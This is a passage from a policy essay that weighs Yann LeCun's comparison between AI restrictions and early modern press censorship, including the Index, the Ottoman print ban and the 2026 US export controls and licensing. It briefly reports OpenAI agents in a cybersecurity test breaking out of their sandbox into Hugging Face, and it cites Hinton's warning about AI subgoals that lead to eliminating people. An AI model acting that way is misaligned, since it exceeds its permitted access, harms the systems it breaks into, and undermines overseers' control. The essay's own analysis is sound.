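The manuals taught magistrates that witchcraft was a conspiracy with the devil and how to prosecute it, so it is plausible that they led to more trials. But the worst trials came about a century after *The Hammer of Witches* first appeared, which leaves room for other causes. In *Witch Trials* (2018), Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ attribute the peak to competition between Catholic and Protestant churches, which prosecuted witches to show that they could protect people from evil. If they are right, printing would still be partly responsible, because it helped create that competition.

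Church censorship probably would not have prevented this harm. The manual's author, Heinrich Kramer, was an inquisitor, and he printed it with a supportive bull from Innocent VIII, the same pope who promoted licensing. It also carried an approval from theologians at Cologne, although historians have questioned whether all of them signed. The censors were looking for heresy, and they did not think this book was heretical. This suggests that, even if AI is dangerous, how well restrictions work depends on who does the licensing and what they look for.

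### What censorship cost Italian scholars and Catholic cities

Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix tried to measure the harm done by censorship in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023). They collected data on members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750, and judged each scholar's quality by their publications. At first, the authors the Church censored were better by this measure than those it didn't. This gap narrowed over time, and the Church also censored a smaller share of authors.

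The gap may have narrowed because the Church was running out of good authors to censor. Blasutto and de la Croix built a mathematical model in which scholars learn from available books and choose between safe subjects and ones that may get them into trouble. In the model, censorship does harm by removing books and by making risky subjects less attractive to talented people. They estimate that censorship lowered average log publications per scholar by 30%, with each effect causing about half of the fall.

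For a scholar with 100 publications, a 30% fall in the logarithm would mean a drop to about 25. Half of the fall comes from scholars changing subjects, which fits Gingerich's view of the harm done by Galileo's trial.

The estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe an Italy without the Index. Italian trade was losing ground to Atlantic ports in the same period, and plague killed a large part of the northern population around 1630. How well a model separates their effects from those of censorship depends on its assumptions. The estimate also covers only scholars' output, not the effect on ordinary Italians' wealth or health.

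Sascha Becker, Francisco Pino and Jordi Vidal-Robert looked beyond Italy in *Freedom of the Press?* (2021). They digitised the Catholic lists of forbidden books, with the authors, printers, places and subjects, and examined how printing and city populations changed afterwards. Printers produced fewer works by the listed authors, as the Church intended. The researchers also found that censorship reduced the spread of knowledge more generally and slowed the growth of affected cities.

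This makes it hard to argue that the Index was simply futile. A printer with money invested in paper and type had more to lose than a reader who left a copy of Copernicus uncorrected. The finding on city growth is less secure. Cities that printed many forbidden books were already unusual. They were often busy commercial centres in contested regions, and war or the flight of Protestant merchants could also have slowed their growth.

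These studies support LeCun better than his own stories do, since they suggest that restrictions well short of a ban on printing still did noticeable harm. They don't settle whether that harm exceeded the harm from printing, because nobody has a convincing way to weigh lost scholarship against lives lost in war.

### The Ottoman ban

LeCun's second example is the Ottoman Empire, which he says banned Arabic printing for 200 years. The usual story is that Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. This story is common in writing about AI; a 2023 essay in the Jewish journal Sapir, for instance, states as fact that Bayezid "outlawed printing altogether".

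Historians have never found either decree. Ayalon writes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that the Tunisian historian Wahid Gdoura traced the story to André Thevet, a sixteenth-century French traveller who apparently relied on rumour. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Schwartz follows the rumour from early modern Europe to nineteenth-century Ottoman writers and twentieth-century historians. She argues that Europeans, who saw the Ottomans as inferior, used it to explain why the Ottomans did not print. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, quoted her conclusion in a post titled *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* in April 2023, the same month that LeCun told Ng about the ban.

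The missing decrees do not prove that printers were free. In *Printing banned by Islam?*, Pearse (2009) reports the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that an early reference to a ban concerned only non-Muslims printing in the Muslims' languages. That would fit LeCun's later version of the ban. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the mid-1490s, and an Armenian press followed in 1567. But in 1529 the rabbis of Salonika forbade Jews to print anything without the permission of six rabbis.

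There is little evidence for the calligraphers' story that LeCun heard from Al Olama. A seventeenth-century report of 80,000 copyists in Istanbul gives it some support, but Ayalon points out that this figure would mean one in three of the city's breadwinners was a scribe or bookmaker. Historians are not sure that copyists had an organised guild, and European scribes failed to stop printing when it threatened their living. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) shows that calligraphers and religious scholars later helped run the state press, but its evidence is mostly from the nineteenth century, so it can't show what copyists wanted in 1500.

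In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to open a press for books in Arabic script. The decree listed about ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous, but Müteferrika printed only sixteen works, in about 10,000 copies. By 1800 Istanbul had produced only 24 works, in about 13,000 copies. European printers produced some 30,000 titles and at least 15 million copies in their first fifty years.

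If a ban had been the main obstacle, lifting it should have made more difference. Ayalon thinks most readers had little need of print, because Muslim scholars valued reciting a text aloud and handwritten copies met the remaining demand. Poverty and illiteracy are less convincing explanations, since Europe had both when Gutenberg started printing. Religious reverence for handwriting can't fully explain it either, because Muslims had used carved blocks to print texts, including the Koran, since the tenth century.

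But under the chief mufti's ruling, Müteferrika could not print books on Islamic law or theology, commentaries on the Koran, or collections of the Prophet's sayings. European printers had relied heavily on religious work in their early decades, so this restriction may have kept him from his best customers. However, presses in Syria and Lebanon, where Christians did print religious books, produced only 29 titles in the same period, so weak demand was probably part of the problem with or without the restriction.

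The dispute about motives is still open. Ayalon cites research by Guy Burak, who argues that leading religious scholars did object to Müteferrika's plan, and Kuru makes a similar case against the revisionists. They may be right that the religious establishment held printing back. LeCun goes further and blames the absence of printing for the decline of Ottoman science. He offers no evidence for this, and low demand for books could have resulted from the decline as easily as from the ban.

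## Whether restrictions on AI resemble censorship of the press

The Ottoman example counts against restricting AI only if language models are enough like books and presses, whatever the Ottomans did about printing. LeCun has academic support for thinking they are. In *Science* in 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans described large models as a cultural and social technology that, like print and internet search, lets people use what others have written. They argued against treating the models mainly as intelligent agents. If they are right, withholding a model is a bit like restricting access to a library.

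"Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", a 2025 paper in Science, compares large models not only to print but also to markets and state bureaucracies, which reorganise information as well as passing it on. Every modern government regulates markets, and hardly anyone calls this censorship. A model could therefore be a cultural technology and still need rules.

### Spreading knowledge and acting on it

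The *Science* article also came before the AI agents of 2026, which use language models to carry out long tasks on computers. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August account by the independent evaluator METR. The agents carried out the break-in themselves, whereas a book can only explain to a reader how to do it. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the break-in and tightened its security, according to Kahn (2026).

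Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blames such incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test their agents. That may well be how the agents got out, but printing presses never had to be tested in closed environments.

New mathematics is a weaker objection to LeCun, since he already makes an exception for mathematics and code. That exception is now a large one, because AI systems have solved problems that had been open for decades. The ability to make discoveries makes models less like presses, but it also makes restricting them more harmful, because people who lose access to a model lose the discoveries it could make as well as existing knowledge.

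Sonja Drimmer, a historian of art and books, challenges the comparison's account of printing. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (2025), she complains that critics of AI dispute claims about what AI will do but accept the slogan that printing democratized knowledge. She points out that printers needed paper, roads and customers who could already read, and that selling more of a commodity at a lower price is not the same as democracy. She adds that much of what printers produced was worthless.

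LeCun's claim that cheap books gave people a reason to learn to read could still be true despite this, since printers could have sold first to people who already read and then created more readers. Drimmer also mentions that Sam Altman uses the slogan to promote AI. LeCun has accused Altman of lobbying for control of the industry, so people on both sides of the dispute over open models use the comparison.

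### Whether a model is speech

American lawyers are arguing over a similar question. U.S. courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. Pre-publication licensing is the classic example. An article on the legal site Lawfare describes a precedent from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program he had written and a paper describing it. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission, which it refused. A district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech, and that the restriction was unconstitutional.

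The case supports LeCun's comparison, because officials had used export rules to license a publication. However, people can read source code, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that even its developers mostly can't interpret. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models still have a claim to be "pure speech" because of the process and materials developers use to make them. But Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's output is not one person communicating with another. For example, ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle even when the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree.

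In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the question is unsettled but believes any system for licensing weights should include the protections that speech would get. These usually include clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court. This is sensible, because a government that wants to stop only dangerous models loses little by explaining its decisions to a judge.

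### Permission to release a model

The American restrictions of 2026 had few such protections. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations working on cyber defence.

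On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company believed officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same software flaws.

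Anthropic then worked with the government on a filter to block the method. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and users regained access to Fable the next day. This closely resembles how the Congregation of the Index suspended books "until corrected", usually without telling owners what to correct. However, Fable's suspension lasted less than three weeks, while Copernicus's readers waited four years for instructions on what to correct.

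OpenAI's experience was closer to the imprimatur. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that on 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and identified them to the government. Reports on 8 July said the administration had approved a broad release.

The end of the export controls did not restore the earlier freedom to publish. In July, Fortune (2026) described the remaining arrangement as essentially a licensing regime. Anthropic has promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has been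 allowed to see it.

Leo X had his 1515 decree on approving books printed, so anyone could learn more about the Church's process than Americans can now learn about how their government approves AI models.

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites the administration's earlier order against "woke AI" and fears that it could secretly demand changes to a model's output before allowing its release. Such demands would be nearly identical to press censorship. Conner gives no evidence that officials have made any, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. LeCun still has good grounds for the comparison, because a government withdrew a widely used product in one evening without explaining why, and the developers of later models had reason to ask its permission.

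### Testing models for danger

Many people who worry about AI also objected to the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds for danger. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

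In July, Amodei explained what he would put in such a law in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants the law to require testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Less capable models would be exempt.

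Before granting an imprimatur, a censor in Rome asked whether a book agreed with doctrine, whereas a safety tester asks whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, and other testers can repeat the experiment. Kahn also compares restrictions on AI to ordinary safety regulation, under which plenty of industries thrive. He was answering David Sacks, a Trump adviser, who had said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences.

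LeCun's comparison of AI with jet aircraft supports Kahn. According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. But aviation authorities have to certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and LeCun does not call this requirement for advance permission obscurantism.

He could still object that the tests would keep open models off the market without a formal ban. Amodei himself says that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open models. If a closed model had a dangerous skill, its developer could put a filter in front of it and pass the test, while an open model with the same skill might have to stay unpublished. Equal rules would then favour companies like Anthropic, whatever Amodei's motives. Amodei answers that the tests should establish whether open models are riskier, and that research may find ways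 to make them safer.

Amodei also disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. LeCun thinks such dangers are greatly overstated. A well-designed test could help settle this disagreement.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, would focus less on controlling AI models and more on regulating their effects, such as fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy. *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (Brookings, 2024), which summarises his book's argument, argues that nobody can dictate the behaviour of thousands of separate models. It cites Leo X as a clumsy example of regulating effects, because he could not control the presses and so controlled what they printed.

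Leo is an odd choice, because he required approval before a book could have any effect. English law after 1695 fits Wheeler's advice better, since printers could publish without permission and answer for it in court. The same approach should work for AI fraud, because a court can order compensation. It would help much less against a pandemic, because people would already be dying by the time there was an effect to regulate.

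### Who plays the Church

LeCun compares Anthropic and its rivals to the Church. At VivaTech, he saw "a big arrogance and superiority complex" in the idea that only a few people can control AI, according to French Tech Journal. LeCun also says, in Belshaw's transcript of the UN speech, that every AI system is biased and that people need a variety of them for the same reason they need a varied press. If a handful of companies supply everyone's assistant, they will have more influence over what people read than any censor in Rome did.

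Many of the people he is attacking also fear these companies and want governments to oversee them. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter signed by 1,324 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, which would limit their own employers (Willison, 2026).

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which calls for "robust legal frameworks" and "independent oversight" of AI. An earlier Pope Leo also sought controls on a new technology, the printing press. But Leo XIV has no Index of Forbidden Books and cannot fine a software company. He also shares LeCun's main worry, and objects to an AI whose morality "is determined by a few".

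Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the launch and welcomed outside critics "who will tell the labs when we are failing". *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) reports that some people took his invitation to speak as papal approval of the company. A firm that welcomes criticism in public may still lobby for rules that suit it.

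The Stationers' Company, which held a monopoly on English printing, is a better parallel for LeCun's charge than the Church. Ali Ekber Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law at McGill, studied how England regulated printing from the 1470s to the early 1700s. According to McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us* (2025), he found that people needed both money and a direct connection to the technology to influence the rules effectively, and that preventing monopoly and censorship depended on involving a wider range of people. Cinar sees the same pattern in technology companies' influence over AI rules today.

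His findings are a warning to people who want public oversight, because the companies that know most about AI will help write the rules. The findings do not show that regulation is a mistake. The English example suggests that authors, readers and smaller developers should also have a say, including LeCun's allies in open source.

The evidence on Anthropic's motives is mixed. Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory to refuse to sign a letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, against restricting open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google signed even though they also depend on selling closed models. If commercial interest fully explained Anthropic's refusal, they would be expected to refuse too.

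The American restrictions have not helped Anthropic either. The June order switched off its best products, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the government's framework leaves out open models. In practice, the restrictions have so far fallen on closed models. That could change, since Amodei mentions reports that some officials are considering stopping American companies from using Chinese open models, a measure he opposes.

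### Harm that nobody can undo

Amodei objects that nobody can withdraw published weights. The same is true of books, as the censors of Copernicus found. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

A surviving copy of an AI model might help someone build a weapon many years after its developer regretted releasing it, whereas a surviving copy of Copernicus's book might persuade a reader that the Earth moves. If models pose that risk, any check has to come before release, which is where safety testing most resembles the imprimatur, the Church's permission to print a book.

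Extinction would be worse than the Thirty Years' War, because Europe recovered from the war and its survivors' descendants had the Enlightenment, but nobody would be left after extinction to enjoy the benefits of AI. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, that an AI could adopt subgoals that give it a reason to get rid of people, even if nobody intended harm.

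To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that humanity's future is worth 1,000 points without advanced AI and 1,100 with it. Suppose also that restrictions would remove the danger completely but reduce the gain by a tenth, leaving 1,090.

| Choice | Average result in points |
|---|---|
| Restrict AI | 1,090 |
| Do not restrict it, with a 10% chance of a war costing 50 points | 1,095 |
| Do not restrict it, with a 2% chance of extinction | 1,078 |
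| Do not restrict it, with a 0.1% chance of extinction | 1,098.9 |

With these numbers, a 10% chance of war is worth taking, because people would recover from the war and keep half of the gain. Extinction would lose all 1,100 points, so even a 2% chance of it is too high, and restriction is the better choice whenever that chance is above about 0.9%.

The result depends heavily on how well restrictions work and how much of the gain from AI is lost to them. If they only halved the 2% risk, they would yield 1,079 points against 1,078, which would hardly justify them. If they removed the risk but also half the gain from AI, they would be justified only if the chance of extinction were above 4.5%. The research on the Index is a reason to take such losses seriously.

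LeCun replies that the chance is negligible, which is why he has the "zero concerns" that Forlini reported. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said current systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear. At VivaTech he compared the security fears to the spam and scams that came with email, which people learned to deal with. The table supports him if the true chance is one in a thousand.

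Gradual progress gives people time to find faults, as it did with cars and jet engines. That time helps only if the serious faults appear while people can still fix them, and if companies then pause to fix them. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for LeCun's optimism, but the break-in is evidence that agents already do things their developers did not intend. The history of printing is not evidence of how likely AI is to cause extinction, because printing presses could not have caused it.

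The Church's fear of printing does, however, show a danger in justifying restrictions by the possibility of an irreversible loss. The Church taught that heresy could send a soul to hell for ever, so an inquisitor could have concluded that even a slight chance of damnation justified burning a book. This kind of argument can justify almost any restriction if the people imposing it also choose the probability of the loss. Those who want to restrict AI therefore need evidence that their opponents can check, such as the results of repeatable tests, which no inquisitor could offer for damnation.
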